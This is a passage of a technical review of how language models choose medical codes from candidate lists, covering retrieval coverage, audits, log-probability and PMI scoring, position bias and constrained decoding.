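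GPT-5.6-Sol scored 81.01% by writing codes without a list. That is nine more correct diagnoses than Qwen got by choosing from a list, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Different models also did the writing and the choosing, and the classifiers that produced the list had learned from thousands of local examples, while GPT-5.6-Sol had seen none. To isolate the effect of the format, the same model would have to do both tasks with the same information.

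The final system got 83.19% right and used the language model for only 31.97% of diagnoses. One small program predicted when the model was likely to help, and another reranked the candidates without the model. Even without this reranking, using the model only when it was likely to help gave 82.13%, compared with 80.41% when it was used every time. So in the cases where the program would have skipped the model, the model must have changed more of the classifiers' first choices from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The final system got 33 more diagnoses right than GPT-5.6-Sol, which may also be partly due to chance.

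### When the search does most of the work

de Almeida and colleagues come closer to a test with a single model. They asked gpt-4o to code the 437 Portuguese expressions from memory, and then gave it the results of a search through 73,563 medical expressions, each labelled with its code. The codes came from the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories.

Without search results, gpt-4o scored an F1 of 0.427. Taking the first search result, with no language model choosing, scored 0.804. The full tables in the study's preprint, *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), show gpt-4o scoring 0.765 with ten results, 0.760 with 20, 0.799 with 50 and 0.807 with 100. It narrowly beat the first-result baseline with 100 results and fell below it with fewer. The later journal article reports that search results raised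 gpt-4o's score by only 0.27 to 0.31, which would leave it below the baseline at every list length. But the article also counts 28 models above the baseline, a count that would include gpt-4o, which ranks 28th in the preprint's tables.

F1 makes these results look better than accuracy would. In this study, a wrong code counts as a false positive, and an empty answer counts as a false negative if the search had found a correct code. For a method that always answers, with accuracy a, this gives

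F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

An F1 of 0.804 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 67.3%, or 294 of the 437 expressions. The precision and recall in the preprint imply that gpt-4o, given ten results, coded about 254 expressions correctly and 57 incorrectly, and returned no code for the other 126. When it returned a code, it was right more often than the baseline, but it often returned no code when a correct one was on the list. OpenAI's o3, the best model with ten results, coded about 326 expressions correctly, or 75%.

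Most of the improvement over writing from memory thus came from the search, since even the best model added only 0.07 to the baseline's F1. The search results restricted gpt-4o's choices and also showed it which code belongs to which expression, so it no longer had to recall the classification. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of having to choose from a list.

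Lengthening the list from ten results to 200 only reduced the share of expressions with no correct code on the list from 16% to 13%. Some of these expressions were too vague for any code, so no list could have covered them. The score of gpt-4.5-preview, the best model overall, rose from 0.856 with ten results to 0.874 with 100, then fell to 0.871 with 200. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 0.512 with ten results to 0.131 with 100.

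The stability of the larger models may not carry over to other lists. Many expressions in this database share a code, so a typical list of 200 contained 18 correct entries, compared with four in a typical list of ten. A list of 200 different ICD codes would usually contain only one correct entry.

The models' tendency to choose an entry rather than return an empty answer extended to meaningless input. One query was just the letter "m". A nearest-neighbor search always returns a set number of entries, however distant they are from the query, so the model still received 20, including "DM", an abbreviation for diabetes, and "mania". DeepSeek-R1 considered whether the user had meant "DM" but chose the code for mania because the word begins with m. Developers need to design and test the system's ability to decline separately.

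### Real codes in the wrong place

Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, counted how often GPT-5 invented codes and how often it misapplied real ones. They gave it the reports from 100 operations to remove meningiomas, tumors of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the German procedure codes that hospitals use for billing. They counted its answer for a report as correct only if the codes covered the whole operation, including extras such as navigation equipment.

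They repeated the test with different reference material. The 662-page official catalogue lists every available code. The rules explain when to use the most common codes for this operation, and the examples are phrases from 50 other reports, paired with the correct codes. The last column counts both nonexistent codes and real codes that GPT-5 matched to the wrong content.

| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly | Nonexistent or misapplied codes |
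|---|---|---|
| None | 44 of 100 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 of 100 | 51 |
| Coding rules | 79 of 100 | 8 |
| Example phrases | 70 of 100 | 2 |
| All three | 86 of 100 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the number of invented codes but didn't raise the number of correct reports. GPT-5 could still invent codes because the catalogue was only an attachment. The result also suggests that GPT-5's main difficulty was knowing when a code applies. A designer can address this by giving the model each candidate's name and the rules for using it. However, Lehmann and colleagues tested only one type of operation at one hospital, and writing equally detailed rules for a whole classification would take far more work.

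The answers contained an average of 94 nonexistent codes and 78 misapplied ones across the five versions of the test. The nonexistent codes were concentrated in about 31 of the 500 answers, while the misapplied codes were spread over about 65. An automatic lookup would therefore have flagged the 31 answers and missed most of the 65. A closed list would have prevented only the nonexistent codes.

### Rare, outdated and mislabelled entries

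Average coverage can be high even when some codes are missing altogether. Kopanichuk and colleagues left out the ICD letters with fewer than four examples, which in the training data were U, V, W and X. This hardly affects a percentage calculated over 1,511 diagnoses, but a system built this way couldn't return U07.1, the code for confirmed COVID-19, even during an epidemic. The system was also less reliable at finding the rare letters that remained, and often replaced them with common ones. Kopanichuk and colleagues leave codes that never appear in training to future work.

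Lists also go out of date. Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices updates its procedure catalogue every year. If a hospital keeps using last year's list, the model can't choose new codes and may choose one that no longer exists, even though every answer passes the software's validity check. An operation from 2024 still needs the 2024 codes if the hospital processes the report in 2026, so the software should store every version of the list and select one by the date of treatment.

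The rules for using codes can change even when the codes don't. de Almeida and colleagues cite a study of sepsis in England, where new coding guidance changed estimates of how many patients died, even though clinical outcomes had not changed. A model trained on older records would keep applying the old rules.

The search can also fail to reach a code that is on the list. One of the Portuguese queries meant "irregular use of medication". The human coders assigned it a code for risk factors, but de Almeida and colleagues tried several searches and found no related expression in the database. In other cases, the database has the expression but labels it badly. The preprint's example is a blood clot in the veins of the brain, for which the coders had accepted two codes for stroke and related diseases. The database linked a nearly identical expression to a code for neurological infections, and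 DeepSeek-R1 chose that code. The model matched the words correctly, so a better model might well have made the same mistake.

### Auditing coverage

To measure coverage, a designer needs a sample of real inputs that people have labeled with correct answers without seeing the system's candidates. If the coders choose only from the ten codes the search returns, they may settle for the nearest one, and measured coverage will be close to 100%. The sample must also be separate from the training data. Kopanichuk and colleagues made sure no source file contributed to both their training and test sets, since near-copies of training examples would have made the list look better than it was.

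During the audit, the designer should record the full candidate list for every input and calculate coverage at several list lengths, as in the table for the Russian diagnoses. If coverage still rises steeply at the current length, a longer list is worth trying. If it has levelled off, finding the missing answers probably requires better descriptions, more synonyms or a different search method. After either change, the designer has to measure accuracy again with the new lists.

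Each error then needs a cause, because the remedies differ:

- The correct answer isn't in the taxonomy, or the system uses the wrong version.
- The answer is in the taxonomy, but the search ranks it too low or can't reach it.
- The answer is on the list, but the model picks something else.
- The input doesn't warrant any answer.
- The reference answer is wrong.

Wrong reference answers are common enough to check for. De Almeida and colleagues' coders marked only one code as correct for the query "drug use", but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for considering two was persuasive, and the researchers concluded that the annotation was mistaken. Ambiguous or incorrect annotations also accounted for about a tenth of the Pangu errors that Gu and colleagues examined.

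The size of the sample limits what an audit can show. With 300 inputs and a measured coverage of 93%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. Even if the list covers all 300 inputs, the true rate of missing answers could still be about 1%. At a hospital with 100,000 visits a year, that would be 1,000 visits whose correct code the system couldn't choose.

Rare codes need a separate sample, because a code that applies to one patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 random notes. The designer can search old records for examples of rare codes, test whether the system retrieves them, and report the result separately from the average. For codes too new to have any records, someone can write a few typical notes and check whether the new code appears among the candidates.

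## Scoring and ranking the candidates

The way a system compares the candidates can matter as much as the size of the model. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) tested open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, got 90.0% right when the program compared the probabilities of the option letters and 55.1% when it compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. A smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 73.1% when the program compared letters.

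### A trained scoring head

The classifiers described so far have a separate output for every label. Sood and Savelka instead trained models with a single output that score one candidate at a time. The program joins the input and the candidate into one text, such as the clinic note followed by "Acute on chronic right heart failure", and the model turns this text into a vector h. The candidate's score is the dot product

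z = w · h

where w is a vector that the model learns in training. In the smallest Qwen3 model it contains 1,024 numbers. Training pushes the correct candidate's score up and the others down, using the same kind of loss as Bohra and Bohra's encoders. Because the output belongs to no particular label, the system can also score a code that it never saw in training. It has to run the model once per candidate, which is affordable for ten codes but not for 74,000.

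Averaged over five benchmarks, the smallest model got 76.8% right with the trained head. Without training, it got 51.8% by scoring the options' texts and 40.7% by scoring their letters. Most of the gain came from the training rather than the head. When Sood and Savelka trained their small models to output the correct letter instead, they scored only two or three points lower, and above 3 billion parameters the difference disappeared.

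A trained head fails most often where labelled examples are scarce. Whether it beats a prompted language model also depends on the task. Across 32 datasets in eight languages, *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that prompting worked better for sentiment, while training on even a few labelled examples worked better for the other tasks. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found a similar split, with trained classifiers beating most prompted models at sorting texts by topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Diagnosis codes also follow guidelines, but a prompt can include some of those guidelines, as in Lehmann and colleagues' test.

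### Adding up log probabilities

A model without such training can make a forced choice by scoring the text of each candidate. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking:

score = log P(token 1 | input) + log P(token 2 | input, token 1) + …

This also takes one run per candidate, though the program can reuse its work on the shared input. The trouble is that the score depends on the answer's wording as well as on how well the answer fits.

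The simpler problem is that the score favors short answers. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an additional token cannot raise the score. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.51 and an answer of six tokens has a probability of 0.26.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler problem, which is that an answer's probability is split among all the ways of wording it, and usually only one of them is on the list. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model might put most of its probability on "bathtub". If the options are a whirlpool bath, a coffee cup, a cup and a puddle, the score ignores that probability, and "puddle" can rank above the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North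 America, but chose "Canada" when the other option read "U.S. of A." Official descriptions of diagnoses are vulnerable to this problem because doctors often word the same diagnosis differently.

There are two common corrections:

length-normalized score = score ÷ number of tokens

question-free correction = log P(answer | input) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt might be just "Diagnosis:". Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so the second correction measures how many times more probable the answer becomes when the prompt includes the note. Researchers call this pointwise mutual information, or PMI.

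The table applies all three scores to the patient whose long-standing right heart failure got much worse within a week. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Tokens | Log probability after the note | Per token | Log probability after "Diagnosis:" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other heart failure | 3 | **−4.5** | −1.5 | −5.5 | 1.0 |
| Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure | 6 | −6.0 | **−1.0** | −8.0 | 2.0 |
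| Acute on chronic right heart failure | 6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −13.6 | **7.0** |

The plain sum picks "Other heart failure", which is short and generic. Dividing by length picks the hypertensive code, because the words after "Hypertensive" are easy to predict. PMI picks the correct code. Its wording is rare, but the note makes it about 1,100 times more probable, compared with less than three times for "Other heart failure".

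PMI helped GPT-3 on most of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tried. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the largest version got 33.2% right with the plain sum, 43.8% after dividing by length and 58.0% with PMI. To check that wording was to blame, they also reversed some questions. As reasons why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" mean nearly the same, but the first had a log probability of about −16 and the second about −20. When the researchers instead scored "the bar closed" after each reason, its log probability was about −12 both times.

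But PMI can also discard useful information. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and many of the wrong endings are strange even without the passage. PMI scored 53.5% on it, the plain sum 57.6%, and the sum divided by length 77.2%. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) found that the three rules chose the same option only about 60% of the time, so a designer has to compare them on labelled inputs.

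The corrections take little extra computation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that dividing by length needs no additional runs of the model, while PMI needs a second probability for each answer. With a fixed list such as the ICD, the program can compute that probability once per code and store it.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competing wordings can't change the top-ranked option if all the text outside the list has less total probability than the gap between the top two options, so no correction is needed in that case. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 and everything off the list has 0.10, adding all of that 0.10 to the runner-up would bring it to only 0.35. Listing the options in the prompt usually moves probability onto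 them, but as the paper's title states, this doesn't always make the model more accurate.

### Estimating every score at once

For lists as long as the ICD, Ma and colleagues tested shortcuts that run the model once instead of once per code. The model reads the patient's record and computes the logits for the first token of its answer. The program then estimates each code's score from these logits, for example by averaging the logits of all the tokens in the code's description. The estimate is crude because it ignores word order. For "Acute on chronic right heart failure", the logit of "failure" reflects how likely the answer is to begin with "failure", even though the word comes last in the description.

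The table compares recall on four clinical tasks for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. The third column shows recall when the model wrote its answer freely and a program matched the text to the list.

| Task | Options | Writing and matching | Best shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 94,739 | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| Procedures | 85,257 | 27.0% | 1.1% |
| Prescriptions | 24,785 | 49.7% | 42.4% |
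| Laboratory tests | 1,622 | 47.0% | 35.5% |

The result for diagnoses looks good, but the best shortcut differed between tasks, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. Looking only at the first token of each description gave the best result for prescriptions and laboratory tests, but only 16.6% for diagnoses. Recall also doesn't account for any wrong codes that a method returns along with the right ones.

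Shortcuts did better than writing mainly for models that couldn't follow the instructions. The base version of Mistral 7B found 18.2% of the correct laboratory tests by writing and 47.4% with the best shortcut. On short lists, shortcuts did much worse than writing when the model was competent. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 58.9% on MMLU by writing and at most 27.0% with a shortcut, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

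The advantage of the shortcuts is speed. Mistral took about 424 seconds per patient to write and match its diagnoses, compared with 7 to 19 seconds using a shortcut. The models tested were all small and from 2024 or earlier, but the results suggest using the shortcuts, if at all, to shorten a long list before choosing from it with a better method.

### One at a time, in pairs or all together

After a search has cut the list to k candidates, a language model can afford to read them properly. Pointwise reranking asks about each candidate separately, for example whether a code fits the note. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, score the reply as

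score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

In pairwise reranking, the model compares two candidates at a time and picks the one that fits better. The simplest score for a candidate is the number of others it beats. In listwise reranking, the model receives all the candidates in one prompt and ranks them.

| Method | Runs for k candidates | Runs for ten | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | k | 10 | Scores aren't comparable across candidates |
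| Pairwise | k(k − 1)/2 | 45 | High cost, and results that contradict each other |
| Listwise | 1, if the list fits in the prompt | 1 | The result depends on the order of the list |

A sorting algorithm reduces the number of pairwise comparisons needed to rank the candidates. If only a winner is needed, a knockout tournament can pick one from k candidates in k − 1 comparisons. When the list is too long for one prompt, a listwise system can rank a few candidates at a time and move along the list.

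Reviews disagree about which method is most accurate. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) puts listwise reranking first, while *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) says that listwise reranking usually does worse than pairwise unless the model is very capable. Both could be right, since only a capable model can keep track of many candidates at once.

Pointwise scores often tie, a problem that better models reduce but don't eliminate. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four models to rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Three of the models, including GPT-4.1 mini, almost always gave multiples of five, which produced many ties. Tie-breaking decided whether the answer was correct on 4.9% of MMLU questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12.7% for GPT-4.1 mini and about a fifth for the two small open models. Comparing the probabilities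 of "yes" and "no" gives finer scores and should produce fewer ties.

Some options also make sense only alongside the others. On questions with an option such as "all of the above", rating each option separately was 12 to 23 points less accurate than using an ordinary multiple-choice prompt. The ICD has similar options, such as "Other heart failure", which is right only if no more specific code fits. A model can't judge that without seeing those codes.

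### Letters and positions

If the system needs only a winner and not a full ranking, the prompt can label the options A, B, C and so on. The program then reads the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales them to add up to one:

P(option A) = P("A" | prompt) ÷ Σ P(letter | prompt) over all letters

Scoring the letters takes a single run of the model. Every answer is one token long, so length and wording no longer distort the score, and the model can compare the options side by side. But the model has to connect each letter with the right text, which very small models can't do reliably. Sood and Savelka's smallest model got 25.6% on HellaSwag with letters, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 36.3% when the options' texts were scored instead. Qwen3-8B did better with letters, getting 80.1% compared with 55.2% with texts. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How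 to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend scoring texts for small models and found letters increasingly competitive as models grow.

Meaningful labels can also cause errors. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested models that choose among named options, each with a definition, and found that when the name and definition conflict, the models tend to follow the name.

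Models favor some option letters over others, even though the letters carry no meaning of their own. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) documented this bias in Llama, GPT-3.5 and other models. Removing the letters notably reduced the bias in most of these models.

Newer models are less sensitive to the position of the correct answer, but not consistently. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MMLU with every correct answer in position A, then with every correct answer in position B, and so on. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

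| Model | Direct answer, English | Step-by-step reasoning, English | Step-by-step reasoning, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models show less of this bias, that written reasoning reduces it, and that models with long reasoning show almost none. The trend with size has exceptions, since DeepSeek-V4 was more sensitive to position than the far smaller Qwen3-8B when both answered directly.

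Average accuracy can also look stable while individual answers change. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of each question and counted how often a model's choice changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer about equally often in every position, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, but its choice changed at least once on 22.5% of MMLU questions. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason first cut the standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the share of questions with a changed answer fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

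Shuffling the options tends to change more answers when the list is long. In Huang and colleagues' tests on customer-service messages, it changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers with two options and 17.0% with twenty. When GPT-6 Luna answered in a single step without written reasoning, shuffling changed 13.2% of its answers on average over five datasets and 27.7% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The letter probabilities were little help in spotting unstable answers. Qwen3-8B's most probable letter had a probability above 90% even on questions where yes/no scores showed uncertainty and its answers often changed.

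A diagnosis coder usually lists the candidate codes in the order the search returns them. An update to the search engine could therefore change the codes that patients receive by reordering the candidates, even if every list still contains the same ten entries.

### Averaging over orders

The standard remedy is to ask the same question with the options in different orders and average the results. Suppose a model choosing between two options is biased towards whichever is labelled A, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 when it is A and 0.4 when it is B. Averaging the log probabilities over both orders gives the correct option a probability of 0.62, so it wins whichever order came first.

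With K options there are K! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten codes. Designers therefore usually average over the K rotations, in which every option takes each position once:

score(option) = (1/K) × Σ log P(option | rotation) over the K rotations

Rotating a list of ten codes takes ten runs, and each run includes all ten codes, so the amount of text grows with the square of the list's length. The answer can still depend on the original order, because a different starting order produces a different set of rotations. For GPT-6 Luna, rotation reduced the share of changed answers from 13.2% to 6.6%.

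Huang and colleagues found that the bias doesn't come only from the positions of the leading options. When they rearranged only the options that Qwen3-8B considered unlikely, leaving the top three where they were, 15.3% of its answers changed. Their own method, Runoff, removes the unlikely options first:

1. The model scores each option separately with yes or no.
2. The program keeps at least the top three, and more if the model is unsure.
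3. The model compares these few in every rotation, starting from the order of their yes/no scores, and the program averages the results.

None of these steps uses the list's original order, so shuffling the list can't change the answer as long as the model responds identically to identical prompts. If four of 20 options survive, the model reads 20 + 4 × 4 = 36 options instead of the 400 that full rotation requires. On the customer-service messages, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question instead of 308.

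Runoff can still drop the correct answer before the final comparison. For Qwen3-8B, the shortlist contained the correct answer 90% of the time, so the final comparison could not get the other 10% right. Runoff also scored lower than full rotation with Gemma 4 12B on MMLU-Pro (57.0% versus 60.1%). Scoring the options separately without the final comparison gave 63.3% on average across both models and all five datasets, compared with 69.0% for the whole method.

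Stability also improved much more than accuracy. Runoff eliminated all order-dependent changes in GPT-6 Luna's answers but raised its accuracy only from 75.4% to 77.0%. That makes sense if the changes occur mostly on questions the model can't answer reliably. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model was right on only about 44% of the questions where its usual answer depended on the order. A designer could send such questions to a human coder. But shuffling can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer in every order, and the model's confidence stayed high on those questions.

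Training can reduce sensitivity to option order without additional runs. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 25.8% of answers from Laya, a small decision model. Training on a few thousand examples with shuffled options cut this to 7.2%, and a new layout that presents the options in parallel cut it to 0.5%. For systems that need a whole ranking, *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes shuffling the list repeatedly and computing the ranking closest overall to the resulting rankings. This improved GPT-3.5's scores by 7% to 18%.

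### Choosing without the question

Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier did even better on some other tests than on MMLU. It was right 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 93% of the time on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag whose makers had tried to remove such clues. Options written by language models seem especially likely to give away the answer. The classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model, compared with 39% on the original. A test may therefore be too easy if a language model invents its wrong options.

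Current models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) asked 12 models to answer questions after seeing only the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, about twice what guessing would give. The models' written reasoning suggests that some used superficial cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but that they also ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model tried to work out the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it picked the right option and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that such success isn't always a flaw, because it draws on knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

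A retrieved list gives the model clues to the answer. From ten heart-failure codes, the model can infer that the note is about heart failure, and if the search puts the best match first, it can also use the order to choose an answer. The same clues will be there when the system is in use, so the accuracy they add is real. But that accuracy comes from the search, and a model that relies on these clues won't correct the search's mistakes.

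This affects how to interpret a gain from replacing free-text answers with fixed options. Suppose a model gets 60% right by writing and 75% by choosing from ten options. Correcting for blind guesses at 10% gives (75 − 10) ÷ 90 = 72%, which still looks like a clear improvement. But suppose the same model gets 40% when it sees only the options and not the question. If it relies on clues in the options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the corrected score is (75 − 40) ÷ 60 = 58%, which is no better than the 60% it got by writing.

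Chandak and colleagues also tested how much multiple-choice results on their mathematics questions can differ from a model's ability to write correct answers. For each question, they compared a program's grade for Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answer with the grade from other test formats. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, which is 1 when the grades agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance.

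| Test format | Agreement with checked free answers |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text | 0.07 |
| All options shown together | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Free answer, compared with the reference by a small language model | 0.97 |

When all the options were visible, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right by choosing but wrong by writing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their answers, and several models changed places in the ranking. A multiple-choice benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to free generation, and the model that ranks highest in free generation may not be the best at choosing from a list.

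It also matters whether the model reasons before or after it sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to a model's other performance only if the model reasoned before seeing the options. A coding system can follow this order too. In Mount Sinai's system, the model describes the diagnosis in words before the search.

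A designer can find out what the model contributes by running the finished system with the notes removed and the candidate lists unchanged. A second run without the notes, this time with the lists shuffled, shows how much of the accuracy in the first run came from the search order. If the model does nearly as well without the notes as with them, it is mostly following the search results or picking common codes, and its errors will fall mainly on patients with unusual diagnoses.

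## Restricting the output while the model writes

Scoring candidates one by one, or showing them all in a prompt, works only for short lists. Constrained decoding, which blocks the tokens that would lead off the list, can handle millions of entries because the computation it needs depends mainly on the length of the answer.

### Following a tree of allowed answers

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduces GENRE, an example of this approach. GENRE decides which Wikipedia article a phrase refers to by writing the article's title. There are about six million titles, averaging six tokens each.

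1. Before any input arrives, the program splits every title into tokens and stores them in a trie, the kind of tree that Smart Reply used for its stored replies. GENRE's trie takes up about 600 megabytes.
2. The model reads the input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program finds the current position in the trie and sets the probability of every token that doesn't continue a title to zero. Researchers call this masking.
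4. In most systems, the program then renormalizes, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
5. The program picks a token, moves along that branch of the trie, and returns to step 2 until the title is complete.

A trie works only when the valid answers form a finite list. Database queries and program code have no such list, so the designer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes using a parser in place of the trie. The parser reads the partial answer after each step and returns the tokens that may come next. The designer needs either access to the model's token probabilities or a provider that applies the restriction itself.

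Tokens don't always match the symbols of a grammar. For example, a single token may contain a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, which the grammar treats as separate symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a way to work out in advance which tokens fit which combinations of symbols, so that the program can look up the mask quickly. If a program forbids tokens that cross a boundary between symbols, the model has to write the same text in unfamiliar pieces, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy.

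De Cao and colleagues tested GENRE with and without restrictions. The table shows its average F1 over six datasets.

| What GENRE could write | F1 |
|---|---|
| Anything | 79.6 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 |
| A title from a short list supplied for each phrase | 88.8 |

Masking added 5.5 points even though GENRE had already trained on nine million examples of Wikipedia links, and the short lists added another 3.7.

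The names of the candidates also affect accuracy. When De Cao and colleagues trained a version of GENRE to write numerical identifiers instead of titles, accuracy on one dataset fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. A model that codes diagnoses should therefore probably write "Acute on chronic right heart failure" and let a program look up the code, I50.813.

Meaningful names also make it easier to extend the list. De Cao and colleagues added 50 articles newer than the training data and gave GENRE only their titles. GENRE identified all 19 whose title exactly matched the phrase in the text, and 14 of the other 31.

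### How masking changes the odds

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid answer, but not how likely it is to do so. Suppose the list has only two entries, "Chronic right heart failure" and "Acute on chronic right heart failure", and the second is correct. The model begins with "Chronic" with probability 0.6 and with "Acute" with probability 0.4. After "Chronic", most of the probability goes to wordings that aren't on the list, such as "Chronic right heart failure with acute decompensation", and only 0.1 goes to the listed one. After "Acute", the listed wording has probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented, and each row treats the rest of the description as a single step.)

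| | Chronic right heart failure | Acute on chronic right heart failure | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Listed continuation | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Whole answer, no restriction | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Whole answer, with masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Whole answer, exact conditioning | 14% | 86% | 0% |

Masking changes nothing at the first step, because both tokens can lead to a listed answer. After "Chronic", only one continuation is allowed, so renormalizing raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. Masking therefore raises the probability of the wrong answer from 6% to 60%. Exact conditioning instead rescales the model's probabilities for whole answers, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.36 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or 86%.

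Greedy decoding has the same problem. Without a mask, it picks "Chronic", continues with an unlisted wording, and returns an answer that a lookup would flag. The mask forces it to continue with "right heart failure" instead. That answer is on the list, as I50.812, but it is wrong, and the lookup no longer catches the error.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without restrictions. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings beginning with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the answers ended in 1, because the model began with 0 about half the time, which left 00000 as the only allowed answer.

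*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of masking with the same grammar on a model that gives every string equal probability. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should come up one time in 17, but under masking it comes up half the time.

Masking doesn't change the relative probabilities of the listed answers if every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a listed answer. It distorts them most when the model is likely to start with certain words but few listed answers begin that way. This seems to be a risk with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which usually lists only one of the many wordings of a diagnosis.

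### Restoring the odds

The exact rule multiplies each token's probability by a second factor:

P(token | text so far, valid answer) ∝ P(token | text so far) × c(token)

Here c is the probability that the model, writing freely after this token, will finish with a valid answer. In the example, c is 0.1 for "Chronic" and 0.9 for "Acute". Masking treats c as 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid answer.

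Computing c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. A program can avoid the problem by scoring each candidate whole when there are ten codes, but not when a grammar allows millions of queries.

The simplest alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid answers until a valid one appears. This keeps the valid answers in the same proportions as when the model writes freely. In the example, 42% of free answers are valid, so this method would take 2.4 attempts on average and return the correct description 86% of the time, more than twice as often as masking. But it takes too long when valid answers are rare.

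A program can also keep several partial answers and compare them as they grow, which is called beam search. In the example, keeping both openings would let it compare 0.06 with 0.36 at the end and choose correctly. This works only if the program doesn't renormalize, since it would then compare 0.6 with 0.4. De Cao and colleagues found that GENRE worked better without renormalizing, perhaps for this reason. Beam search can still drop the correct answer if too many other openings score higher early on.

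Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that uses its own attempts to estimate c, the share of probability after a word that goes to allowed wordings. It starts with ordinary masking. If its first answer is "Chronic right heart failure", it records that 0.9 of the probability after "Chronic" went to forbidden wordings and lowers its estimate of c from 1 to 0.1. On the next attempt, it picks "Chronic" only 13% of the time. Once it has also tried an answer starting with "Acute", it has the exact odds.

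Real grammars have far more branches. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can avoid an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

In Park and colleagues' tests, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 answers to one programming problem were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another problem, where ASAp converged slowly, only 69 were correct, compared with 363 under masking. Even perfect convergence would only restore the model's own relative probabilities, which help only if they tend to favor the right answer.

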